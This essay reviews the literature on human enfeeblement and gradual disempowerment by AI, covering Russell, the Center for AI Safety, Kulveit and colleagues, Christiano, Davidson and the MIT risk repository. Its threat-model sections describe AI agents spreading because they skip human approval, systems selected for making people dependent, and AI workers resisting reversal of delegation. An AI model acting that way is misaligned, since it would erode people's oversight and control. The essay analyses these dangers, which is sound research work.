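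The trillion years may also exaggerate how much is at stake. In the interview Russell describes them as time spent learning to be competent human beings, which includes learning to talk, make friends and bring up children. Most of the reasons for learning these things would survive even if machines did all the paid work. People would lose the incentive to learn how to run civilisation, which far fewer people ever learned. That loss is enough to support Russell's conclusion about autonomy, but it would be narrower than the end of human learning.

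Wiblin also objected that people would not remain supervisors for long. He expected the practical benefits to be so great that people would hand over almost everything to AI within a couple of generations. They could then throw parties or do whatever they found most fulfilling. Russell replied that what people find fulfilling depends on their culture. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that people with free time will naturally take up painting or poetry, but it doesn't show that a culture of good parties would be a disaster. Russell mostly relies on his own judgement for that claim, saying that "to me" it would be a disaster.

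### What reviewers objected to

In *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), a *Nature* review excerpted on the website Book Marks, the critic David Leslie attacked the book's general thesis. He called Russell's account of intelligence inconsistent and was not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. If it never does, people will always have some work that machines can't do, and so some practical reason to learn. But they may still stop learning a trade once machines do it well and cheaply, so enfeeblement could begin without such a species.

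In *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a Physics Today reviewer objected to Russell's definition of beneficial machines as a confusing utilitarian view. Russell defines them as machines whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. This definition does need more detail to deal with enfeeblement. A person may want to finish a report tonight and also want to be able to write one next year, and a machine can't always serve both objectives. Russell answers that preferences concern complete futures, so the machine should weigh the two together.

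John Gilbey, in *Times Higher Education*, was more sympathetic. He agreed that the solution to machine dependence is probably cultural, and thought the necessary movement would take engagement, education and deliberation.

The psychotherapist Mark Vernon made the most relevant criticism in the *Church Times*. Russell writes that people will need to become good at "the art of life itself", but Vernon thought the book gave little sense of what that might involve. Russell was somewhat more specific in the 2020 interview. He expected that useful human work would increasingly be personal, such as caring for children and the elderly, and said that people do this work badly now because nobody has invested in understanding it. He thought that an orthopaedic surgeon earns far more than a babysitter partly because the surgeon draws on a trillion dollars of research, and that decades of similar research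 into human happiness could turn care into a skilled and respected profession.

This would answer some of Vernon's complaint and give people a practical reason to keep learning. It would do less for autonomy, because a society of superb carers might have a strong sense of purpose and still have nobody who could tell whether the machines were running the power grid properly.

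## The Center for AI Safety: dependence produced by competition

In the Center for AI Safety's account, enfeeblement results from competition, because a company will go out of business if it keeps paying people to do what machines do more cheaply. Russell's account starts with a person who sees no point in years of hard study. Both end with a population that can't run its own civilisation, but they call for different remedies, since a determined person can study anyway, while a company that keeps its human workers may go bankrupt.

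Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center, and Mazeika wrote the earliest of the relevant texts in 2022, when both were at universities. They list enfeeblement as one of eight "speculative hazards", alongside weaponised AI, deception, power-seeking and others. In the paper's appendix, they already explain it partly by competition. As the world speeds up, organisations may "voluntarily cede control to AI systems in order to keep up", after which people become economically irrelevant and have little reason to learn anything.

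The appendix also explains why this would be bad, using objective list theory, the view that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view an enfeebled world is undesirable even if everyone in it is content. Hendrycks and Mazeika can therefore tell people who think carefully and still choose an easy life that they are missing something good, a reply Russell lacks. But many philosophers reject objective list theory, and a reader who thinks a good life is simply a pleasant one has no reason to accept the reply. The paper's other complaint, that people would have less control of the future, doesn't depend on the theory.

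*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the Center wrote for a wide audience in 2023, replaces the list of eight with four causes of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI. It now discusses enfeeblement under the AI race, in one paragraph and a figure caption about competition between companies. It also illustrates enfeeblement with a short story about an "autonomous economy" and, in a sentence near the end, calls it an existential risk.

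Hendrycks's later textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, organises its opening chapter around the same four causes. The book has headings for deception and power-seeking but not for enfeeblement. The *AI Race* page on its website summarises the dangers of racing as war, mass unemployment and lost control of economies and militaries, without mentioning lost skill. The term survives in a web summary that the Center for AI Safety still had online in December 2025, which warns of "human enfeeblement as we cede control of civilization to AI" but adds nothing to the 2023 argument.

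Treating enfeeblement as a consequence of racing made it more believable. People already know that companies replace expensive workers with cheaper machines, so the hazard no longer needed an explanation of its own. The change also affected who should address the problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika present their eight hazards as concerns that empirical research can make less likely. One research direction they propose, building machines that recognise the value of autonomy, knowledge and the exercise of reason, might help with enfeeblement directly. If the cause is a race, however, it is mainly up to regulators and diplomats to stop it.

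Stopping competition would be enough to prevent enfeeblement only if nothing else caused it. A country with a single AI supplier and no foreign rivals could still become dependent on AI for Russell's reasons, and a policy aimed only at racing would not prevent this. *The AI risk repository* lists competitive dynamics and overreliance as separate risks, which avoids treating competition as the only cause but omits the connection between the two.

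### How competition produces dependence

In the *Overview*, the mechanism has roughly five steps:

1. AI does more and more tasks faster and more cheaply than people. Companies that keep using people fall behind, as a clothing company with manual looms would fall behind one with industrial looms.
2. Companies and individuals hand over more functions, with less supervision. In the Center's story this begins with drafting emails and ends with whole departments.
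3. AI systems increasingly deal with one another, so business becomes too fast and complex for people to follow. The only practical way to cope is to use still more AI.
4. AI does nearly all intellectual work and eventually nearly all physical work, which leaves people with few incentives to learn.
5. People lose their understanding of how civilisation works. They depend on AI completely and are "no longer in effective control".

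Russell's argument has no equivalent of the third step. In his account, people who want to take back a task have to spend years learning it, whereas in the Center's account they might know how to do it and still be too slow. An engineer on the pension team may be as skilled as ever but can check only ten changes a day, while the agents release four hundred. Skill can therefore become useless before anyone has lost it, and people then have less reason to pass it on.

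Suppose a ministry invites bids to maintain its pension software. One company keeps its engineers in practice by having them write a fifth of the code themselves, and bids £10 million. Its rival leaves everything to AI agents and bids £8 million. The service looks the same, so the ministry takes the cheaper bid. The losing engineers no longer have the work that kept them in practice, even if they are diligent and far-sighted and their managers believe strongly in human skill.

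Personal resolve would help more in Russell's version of enfeeblement. A few thousand people who insisted on learning engineering could preserve the knowledge, much as chess players preserve theirs. Competition wouldn't stop them doing this in their spare time, but it would keep them out of the organisations that run things, so they might preserve the knowledge without having any control.

States are under similar pressure. The *Overview* describes hypothetical military leaders who would prefer every country to automate less but don't trust their adversaries to hold back. They remove people from more and more decisions because a human response takes too long. The *Overview* suggests they might rationally accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. This pressure may be harder to resist than the pressure on companies, since a company that declines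 to automate risks only bankruptcy. However, the skills at stake are those of officers, not the whole population.

The mechanism depends on employees being a net cost to their companies. If a person working with AI did better than AI alone, companies would gain a competitive advantage by keeping skilled staff. The Center answers that such partnerships don't last. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but better programs have removed most or all of that advantage. Chess is a good precedent for tasks with a clear measure of success, but other work may take longer to follow it.

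The comparison with looms supports the Center's argument less than it seems to. Industrial looms ruined many hand weavers, but people then learned to design, run and repair the new machines, and the knowledge of how to make cloth survived. The Center replies that AI agents as capable as people could do the new jobs too. Its argument for enfeeblement, as opposed to ordinary disruption, therefore requires AI that can do essentially everything, including the work that automation creates.

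Competition also explains less of the process than the Center's summary suggests. The *Overview* says that people may give up functions "out of convenience", which is much closer to Russell's explanation, and its paragraph on enfeeblement cites only his *Human Compatible*. Companies' need to survive explains why they stop hiring skilled people, but not why people with plenty of free time would stop learning. To explain that, the Center has to borrow Russell's claim that people learn mainly because they must.

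Neither text offers much evidence that people would become enfeebled. The only citation in the 2022 appendix entry is to an encyclopedia article on well-being, which bears on why enfeeblement would be bad but not on whether it will happen. The 2023 paragraph relies on Russell's book, which is mostly argument. For other dangers, the Center cites actual cases, including a drug-discovery system that generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours and the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people and which it attributes partly to Boeing's rivalry with Airbus. The Boeing case is evidence that competition can make companies careless about safety, but not that it makes a population forget how to do things.

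### The argument from natural selection

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) sets out the more general evolutionary argument behind this mechanism. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Genes are only one way of meeting these conditions. AI systems also meet them, because the systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new systems on old ones and imitate their rivals' successes, and customers adopt some systems more than others.

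Even a weak preference among customers can have a large effect. Suppose that half the AI agents in an industry wait for a person to approve their decisions and half do not. Each year, companies replace every ten agents that wait with ten similar ones, but replace every ten that don't wait with twelve. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how traits spread. When copying is faithful, it reduces to

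Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *w* is an agent's rate of copying, w̄ is the average rate, and *z* is 1 for an agent that doesn't wait and 0 for one that does. The change in the first year is 0.05 / 1.1, so the unsupervised share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. It reaches 86% after ten years and 97% after twenty, although nobody ever decided to abolish supervision.

Hendrycks calls traits "selfish" if they help an AI system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything. Making people dependent can be one of these traits. People readily switch off an assistant they can do without, but they keep one that runs their business or knows things nobody else does. Over time, the assistants still in use will tend to be those people can't do without. This part of the argument is the most relevant to enfeeblement because it means that selection promotes dependence, which is then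 not just a side effect of cheap labour.

The *Overview* argues that people's choice of which AI systems to build is largely nominal, because developers who select for restraint lose to those who select for performance. This is its reply to the objection that AI development is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild, since people do the selecting. Its main example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and adopted a "capped-profit" structure four years later to raise money. Some of its safety-minded employees then left to found Anthropic, which also concluded that it had to sell products. These are good examples of commercial pressure on well-meaning people, but companies under pressure can still choose what they build, and a law that applied to all of them could change which choices are profitable.

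Lewontin's conditions are also very easy to meet. Hendrycks illustrates them with web browsers. Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer died out, Chrome spread, and rivals copied it, but browsers haven't taken control of anything. Hendrycks would say that selection becomes dangerous when it acts on agents, which can plan and act on their own, and he accepts that the real question is how intense the pressure will be. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the three conditions do little to support the alarming conclusion, which depends mostly on claims about how capable AI will become and how fiercely companies and states will compete.

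If those claims are right, making each AI system obedient would not be enough. Hendrycks points out that in 2010 one part of the US government was urging Americans to eat more cheese while another was urging them to eat less saturated fat, though each was doing its job. In the same way, an obedient AI will help one company underbid a competitor that keeps its engineers in practice, and a second obedient AI will help the next company do the same.

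In the Center's scenario of the autonomous economy, catastrophe comes when selfish AI systems pursue their goals without regard for human wellbeing and people are too dependent to stop them. Enfeeblement contributes to this disaster but is not quite the disaster itself, which suggests classifying it more modestly, as something that makes other hazards worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough formula in which risk grows with the hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability, and shrinks with their ability to cope. Enfeeblement would reduce that ability, so it could make a war or a rogue AI much more dangerous, even if a helpless population with reliable machines might carry on indefinitely.

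### Whether the Center's remedies would preserve skill

The Center's proposals against racing include safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. They mainly address the fear that competing developers will release dangerous systems. Enfeeblement comes largely from competition among the companies and governments that use AI, which may continue even if a measure ends the race among developers.

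Safety regulation could make dependence worse. If the law ensures that AI agents are reliable, the ministry has one less reason to keep engineers who can work without them. Hendrycks recommends regulating AI as the United States regulates aviation, where an agency must approve new aircraft before they enter service. But aviation regulators also license pilots, and that part of the model would preserve skill. A similar rule could require every company bidding for the pension contract to employ engineers who restore the system by hand once a year. The honest bidder would no longer lose for keeping its staff in practice, because its rivals would have the same expense. The Center's diagnosis supports such a rule, but its suggestions don't include one.

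International coordination would preserve skill only indirectly, by protecting such a rule from foreign competitors who ignored it. On its own, it would mostly slow things down. It would also be hard to sustain, since Grey and Segerie note that cooperation on AI safety has to last for years or decades, while one government may abandon what the last one negotiated and each party is tempted to let the others bear the burden. The *Overview* argues that inspectors could track the advanced chips needed to develop AI much as they track uranium. Enforcement would be even harder for enfeeblement, because tracking chips may show who is training a powerful system but not whether anyone in a pensions ministry still understands the pension system.

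Public control, which the Center models on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory run jointly by many countries, would remove much of the pressure on developers. Companies buying AI from a public laboratory would still compete with one another and would have the same reasons to replace their staff. But public ownership could solve a problem that Russell's well-designed machine can't. If there were only one provider, the junior engineer whose assistant gave a hint instead of the corrected code couldn't switch to a rival that would supply the code. This would, however, give one institution great power over how everybody works and learns, and the *Overview* itself includes concentrated power among the dangers it describes.

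The Center also proposes meaningful human oversight of important decisions, which comes closer to preserving skill because an overseer has to understand what the AI is doing. But its justification is that AI is not reliable enough to act alone, which becomes less true as AI improves. Hendrycks expects companies to drop their checks after months or years in which nothing needs correcting. A requirement meant to keep people capable would need a justification that still applied when AI was nearly always right.

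The *Overview* makes another useful proposal in its discussion of rogue AI rather than racing. It says nobody should deploy AI where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, as in critical infrastructure. If followed strictly, this rule would keep AI agents out of the pension system until the ministry could run the system without them. To show that it could, the ministry would have to keep people who knew how to run it.

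## The gradual disempowerment literature: lost influence rather than lost skill

People could lose control of their civilisation without losing their skills. In the Center for AI Safety's account, competition first makes people's skills useless, and then the skills decay. The argument for gradual disempowerment depends only on the first step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, which they presented at a leading machine-learning conference.

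They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well, and give two reasons. People have explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people in ways nobody designed as a control. A company needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers, an army needs soldiers and a newspaper needs readers, so each has to keep enough of them alive, able and willing. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, summed this up in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

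When AI does the work, institutions no longer need people to do it, and people lose the influence that came from being needed. This can happen without anyone abolishing elections or the AI disobeying anyone. AI may also pursue an institution's existing goals more effectively, including goals that already serve people badly.

### The economy, culture and the state

Economists often object that people will always find some paid work. By comparative advantage, even if machines are better at everything, it is still worthwhile to leave people the tasks at which they are least bad. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks dealing with people could cost more than their work is worth. For comparison, few companies would want to hire twelve-year-olds, even at a dollar an hour. Wiblin, again the interviewer, added that machines might eventually work for less than it costs to feed a person, in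 factories and offices where a human would only slow things down. People would then lose their wages, the power to strike, and much of the spending that makes companies care what they want.

Culture is the most original part of the argument and the hardest to state precisely. Ideas and customs spread by imitation, and in the past a culture that badly harmed its members tended to weaken the society that held it. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as opposed to violence and sex. If machines do the work, a society can adopt ruinous ideas and stay productive. Machines will also make more of the culture and pass it to one another. Duvenaud sees a mild version of the problem in short online videos, which viewers regret watching and makers know are clickbait. A maker who switches to long educational films loses views, and giving every maker an obedient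 AI would not change that.

Duvenaud argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries mainly because freedom and private property produced the most growth. A government that gets revenue and military strength from machines could neglect schools and ignore protests without becoming poorer or weaker. It might even gain an advantage over governments that take time to consult people.

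*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how gradual disempowerment might happen inside a government. In its account, once AI systems allocate resources at high speed, officials treat human deliberation as a bottleneck and remove it. The paper calls short-sighted policy the primary mechanism of disempowerment in such a government. This seems too strong, because citizens who no longer pay for the state would lose influence even if it planned decades ahead.

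Each of these domains normally helps defend people in the others. Voters can demand a new law when companies mistreat workers, and newspapers can expose a government that misbehaves while workers strike against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losing influence in one domain therefore weakens it in the others. For example, people without wages might stop paying for newspapers, unions and political parties, which would come to rely on money from AI companies. The public would then hear mostly that automation is going well, and voters would be less likely to support a tax that could have replaced their wages.

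The same connections could also protect people. Voters who still have power can use it to defend their incomes, and people with incomes can pay for journalism that defends their votes. So the argument depends on an initial loss that the other domains fail to repair. Lost wages are the obvious candidate, and most of the dispute is about whether property ownership or state payments could make up for them.

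### Skill and leverage

The abstract of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't use the word enfeeblement or mention lost skill. It says that AI replaces human labour and cognition, which could happen even if people remained good at both. When lost skill does appear in this literature, it is usually a result of lost importance or something that makes matters worse. *Gradual disempowerment*, an introductory article by 80,000 Hours, describes officials discovering that they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them. Duvenaud expects investors to stop funding universities because machines give a better return than educated people. His order of events is the reverse of Russell's, in which people stop learning and lose their autonomy as a result.

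In this account, people lose leverage, meaning the ability to make an institution worse off by withdrawing something it needs. A person can have either leverage or skill without the other.

Suppose a government collects £100 billion a year, including £80 billion from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike that stopped these taxes for a month would cost it about £6.7 billion. AI then takes over most of the work, and the government collects £95 billion from AI companies and only £5 billion from everybody else. The same strike now costs it about £0.4 billion, and the trains and power stations keep running. The strikers may all have engineering degrees and have read the budget closely enough to find the clause that cuts their pensions. But they have very little to bargain with except their votes, which are less dangerous to ignore now that a strike would do little damage.

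Suppose that in another country nobody can repair a substation or do long division, and AI contractors supply the electricity. The contractors earn income only from vouchers that residents assign to them each month, and an independent system cuts a contractor's computing power in proportion to the vouchers it loses. After a blackout, 300,000 of one contractor's million customers move their vouchers elsewhere, so it loses 30% of its machines. These residents have lost their know-how as completely as Russell fears, but the contractors still depend on them.

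Their position has weaknesses. Residents can notice a blackout, but they would probably not notice that a contractor had skipped ten years of maintenance. The voucher rule also protects them only while something enforces it, and an ignorant population might not realise that the rule had stopped working.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a mathematical version of lost influence for one person who relies on an AI adviser. It defines disempowerment at time *t* as

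Dis_t = V_alone − E[V_t]

Here V_alone is how well the person could have done at the start with no adviser, and E[V_t] is how well they can now expect to do, both judged by their original preferences. If the person could have reached 60 alone and now expects 45, the loss is 15. A credit for a benevolent adviser reduces the loss. The paper describes a person whose goals stay the same but who becomes less able to achieve them through their own choices. It leaves out advisers who change what the person wants, though such changes are the main worry about culture.

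### Christiano and Kasirzadeh

The best-known precursor is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that machine learning will make it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. For example, trial and error can find ways to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't easily help that person work out whether they should. Institutions will therefore pursue stand-ins for what people care about, and over time these will diverge from the real goals. A police force might reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors might own shares in very profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

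For a while, people notice these failures and choose better measures. Eventually choosing them also becomes too complicated for human reasoning. Some countries slow down and fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In a related scenario with more automated armies and bureaucracies, leaders keep their nominal authority but discover one day that neither people nor machines carry out their orders.

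Christiano presents this as the result of researchers failing to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and his co-authors make the bolder claim that something similar could happen even if researchers succeed. The investors in Christiano's account can't see that they have lost control, while the citizens in Duvenaud's may see it clearly but be unable to agree on a response.

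The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which are sudden, from "accumulative" ones. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises the accumulative kind as a build-up of less severe harms, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. These wear down a society's resilience until a sequence of failures causes irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore ends in breakdown, as Forster's *The Machine Stops* does, whereas in the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues everything could keep working, but no longer for people's benefit.

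### Whether people could take the work back

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, where he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. If AI systems are counted as people, he said, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

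*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October 2026, makes a more modest argument that doesn't require the AI to resist. An organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. For example, a ministry may be unable to stop its AI agents without leaving pensioners unpaid. The paper's test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", not whether people have a nominal right to withdraw it.

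By this test, a ministry can improve its position without using less AI. The paper mentions independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for switching over. If the pensions ministry could pay everyone from an older system for two weeks, the minister could stop the agents and investigate, and could credibly threaten to replace their supplier. Skill therefore matters to the argument about leverage, because engineers who can run the system by hand make refusal possible.

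The paper also separates two routes to an existential catastrophe. With *E* for the existential outcome, *C* for a civilisation-scale disaster, and *Q* for the chance of avoiding the existential outcome if that disaster happens,

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The last term can include gradual disempowerment, since people may permanently lose their influence without any disaster. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 10%, that *Q* is 90%, and that there is a 2% chance of an existential outcome with no disaster. The total risk is then 3%, of which only 1% involves a disaster, so someone who planned only for disasters would miss two-thirds of it. These figures are invented, and real ones can't be derived from the equation. The paper adds that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent.

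### Owners, voters and leaders

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes, is the most detailed criticism. Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages but doesn't see why humanity would become poor. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied workers could push their pay down to subsistence level, and governments could tax the rest. Competition also doesn't obviously require AI systems to own property, because an investor can let an AI manage a fortune unsupervised and still keep the profits.

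Davidson makes similar points about culture and the state. He argues that machines may produce most films and arguments, but people with money will decide which ones succeed. People who fall for harmful ideas will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are flourishing. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most. If their AI is truthful, it will warn them that they are about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson expects power to concentrate in a small group. He guesses that, if technical alignment is solved, a future in which everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

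Kulveit has answered that formal ownership may not bring real control. In Britain, tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. Shareholders of AI-run companies might end up in a similar position. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, and this matters more to people without wages, who can't earn back savings they lose. On culture, Kulveit objects that consumers' tastes aren't fixed, because whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what people want to buy.

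The British comparison shows that formal and real power can separate, but not that they do so peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded one king in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688. A closer parallel might be a large pension fund, whose members own a lot of industry but seldom influence it. But they still get their pensions, which is Davidson's point.

Duvenaud gives two reasons why good advice might not be enough. Leaders can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have AI that is fully on their side, since such an AI could organise a very effective protest. The second reason is persuasive about ordinary citizens, but it doesn't apply to the people in charge, who would have the best AI available. Davidson therefore seems right that the argument doesn't show that every human would be disempowered.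 But the several billion people who own little and have no role in government would still be disempowered.

Davidson also tries to build a better version of the argument. In it, about twenty leading AI companies form several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. Companies do better if they use AI systems that sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own, and people adopt beliefs that excuse this, such as that it isn't their place to judge what an AI wants, or that they don't care what happens in twenty years. Most choose AI systems that play down the danger. A cautious minority invests sensibly and keeps some control, but its share shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected. It depends less on institutions' incentives than on people preferring not to know, so it shares much with Russell's worry about "myopic, lazy humans".

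*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, connects this kind of personal failing to the larger argument. It examines AI use that distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, and notes that deferring to an AI need not do either. If human-AI teams with this problem still outcompete people working alone, important work will increasingly reflect values that the people involved don't really hold.

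Davidson's remaining objection is that a gradual problem gives people years to study it, and that they will understand it much better once it has begun. This is a good reason not to settle every policy now. But dependence also grows during those years, and a pensions ministry that waits to see whether it needs a fallback system may by then have dismissed the people who could build one.

### Whether states could replace lost wages

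Duvenaud doubts that the obvious response to lost wages, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would be stable. If people's only income came from the government, they could get ahead only by persuading it to pay their group more. Many would become more or less full-time activists, and a government under that much pressure would have a reason to limit their influence. Supporting people might also start to look irresponsible, because the resources that keep one "legacy human" alive could perhaps run many digital beings that seemed more deserving.

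According to this reply, redistribution could keep people fed, but an income from the state gives the recipient no leverage over the state, whereas an employer loses labor when a worker quits.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts much of the argument and concludes that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after people. It compares the future state to countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live on oil revenue rather than their citizens' labour, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent a great deal of oil money on public jobs, health care and subsidies. These two countries are better evidence that a state that doesn't rely on its citizens' taxes may still support them generously while giving them little say in how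 it rules.

Norway is a more encouraging case. It also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one. This supports the paper's advice to act early, since institutions that people build while they have leverage may outlast some of the conditions that produced them. But Norway isn't a full test, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax.

### Whether usefulness explains power

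In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin described liberal democracy as a modern aberration that appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution because it made countries richer and stronger. There is some truth in this, but being useful has never been enough to give people power. Slave owners depended heavily on slaves. After the Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe, peasants in the west gradually became freer, while landlords in much of the east later tightened serfdom. Duvenaud mentions North Korea to show how weak popular control can be, but North Korea needs its workers and soldiers, so it also shows that a government can depend on people and treat them terribly. To have leverage, people must be able to withhold what they provide, which usually requires organisation and some legal protection.

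Some people also have power without being economically useful. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them and politicians are afraid to offend them. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among workers, who have parents and expect to grow old, which may be why the arrangement lasts. No country has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work nobody needs, so we can't tell from history whether such voters would keep their power.

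Jedlička objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both treat technology as driving history and people as passive. In their accounts, feedback loops only make matters worse. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people may or may not walk through. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI might set off a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. The course of events could then branch or reverse.

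This is a fair criticism of a story in which society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. It applies less well to Duvenaud, who expects a lot of activism. He also thinks the most likely ending is sudden, with a coup or some strange new kind of government taking over after people's ties to the state have weakened for some time. Opposition also doesn't guarantee that ordinary people win. It is more likely to succeed while employers and armies still need the protesters, so Jedlička's upheaval would protect them better if it came early.

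### The proposed measures

According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Kulveit and colleagues first suggest that researchers track how much influence people and AI systems have over the economy, culture and politics, and agree on warning signs in advance. They also suggest that governments require human oversight and tax AI revenue progressively, and that cultural norms support human agency. Other proposals are to make democratic procedures more robust, keep AI systems understandable, and give people AI delegates that represent them while remaining competitive. The most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", which would try to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems in line with human values.

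Most of these measures aim to preserve influence rather than competence. A tax on AI would not improve anyone's engineering skills, and a good delegate might make it easier to stay ignorant. Understandable AI is a partial exception, since people would still need the skill to understand it. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear which interventions would work best and recommends research for now. A sensible early measurement for the pensions ministry would be how long it could keep paying people with the AI agents switched off.

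## Overreliance and loss of agency in general lists of AI risks

Russell and Kulveit each argue at length about a single danger, while people who compile general lists of AI risks have to name each danger, define it briefly and place it among the others. An official who needs a checklist is more likely to use one of these lists than to read *Human Compatible*, so it matters where enfeeblement appears on them.

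### Two categories in the MIT repository

*The AI risk repository* combines existing lists of AI risks. In April 2024 researchers at MIT and elsewhere searched academic databases and selected 43 documents, from more than 17,000 records, that proposed a general classification of AI risks. By December 2025 they had added 31 more on the advice of experts. They copied out all 1,725 risks the documents named, then tried to sort them into an existing taxonomy of risks from language models, changing its categories until every usable entry (87% of the total) fit. The resulting taxonomy has 24 categories in seven domains.

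The domain on human-computer interaction has two categories. "Overreliance and unsafe use" covers people who treat an AI system as human, trust it too much, or come to depend on it emotionally or practically. It also covers criminals exploiting that trust and people using AI inappropriately in a medical emergency. According to the definition, overreliance can compromise autonomy and weaken social ties. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions to AI, and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become "cognitively enfeebled".

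This second category is the closer match, but its wording describes a person, not a civilisation. Feeling disempowered is also different from being disempowered, since the investors in Christiano's essay feel fine while their advisers manipulate them. A pensioner who feels powerless may also be about to win an appeal.

Other parts of the argument for enfeeblement are spread across the list's categories. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers and states that race to release unsafe systems, but not a ministry that takes the cheaper bid. Reduced appreciation of human skill is listed under the devaluation of human effort, in the socioeconomic domain. The compilers put each risk in the single most relevant category and, as they acknowledge, could not record how risks interact. This omits little for many risks, but it hides the link between competition and enfeeblement that is central to the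 Center for AI Safety's account.

The source documents were unlikely to say much about enfeeblement. On average, each covers eight of the 24 categories, so the average category appears in about a third of them. The compilers also excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. They accepted only documents whose main purpose was to classify risks, which rules out *Human Compatible*. Enfeeblement could therefore enter only through works that mention it briefly, such as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which covers it under the AI race.

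Enfeeblement is also unusual in its cause. The compilers sorted the entries by whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether the harm is intended, and whether it comes before or after the AI's release. The most common combination, at 18% of all the risks, is a human deliberately doing harm with a released system. The second most common, at 14%, is a released system doing harm by accident. Enfeeblement would most naturally count as harm people cause themselves unintentionally after release, a combination that accounts for 4%.

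### What 272 experts were asked

In late 2025 some of the same researchers asked 272 experts to compare the 24 categories. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most eminent among them. The experts came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America, and 214 completed all three rounds.

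For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they judged each level to be by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and once assuming that these bodies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to quantify, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

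Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, had the highest chance in the top five, at 21.5%. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

Neither of the human-computer interaction categories is among the five most severe risks or the five that stayed above 10%. Both therefore fall between 5% and 10% with mitigations, as do competitive dynamics (7%) and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes (9%). Overreliance ranked 20th by average severity.

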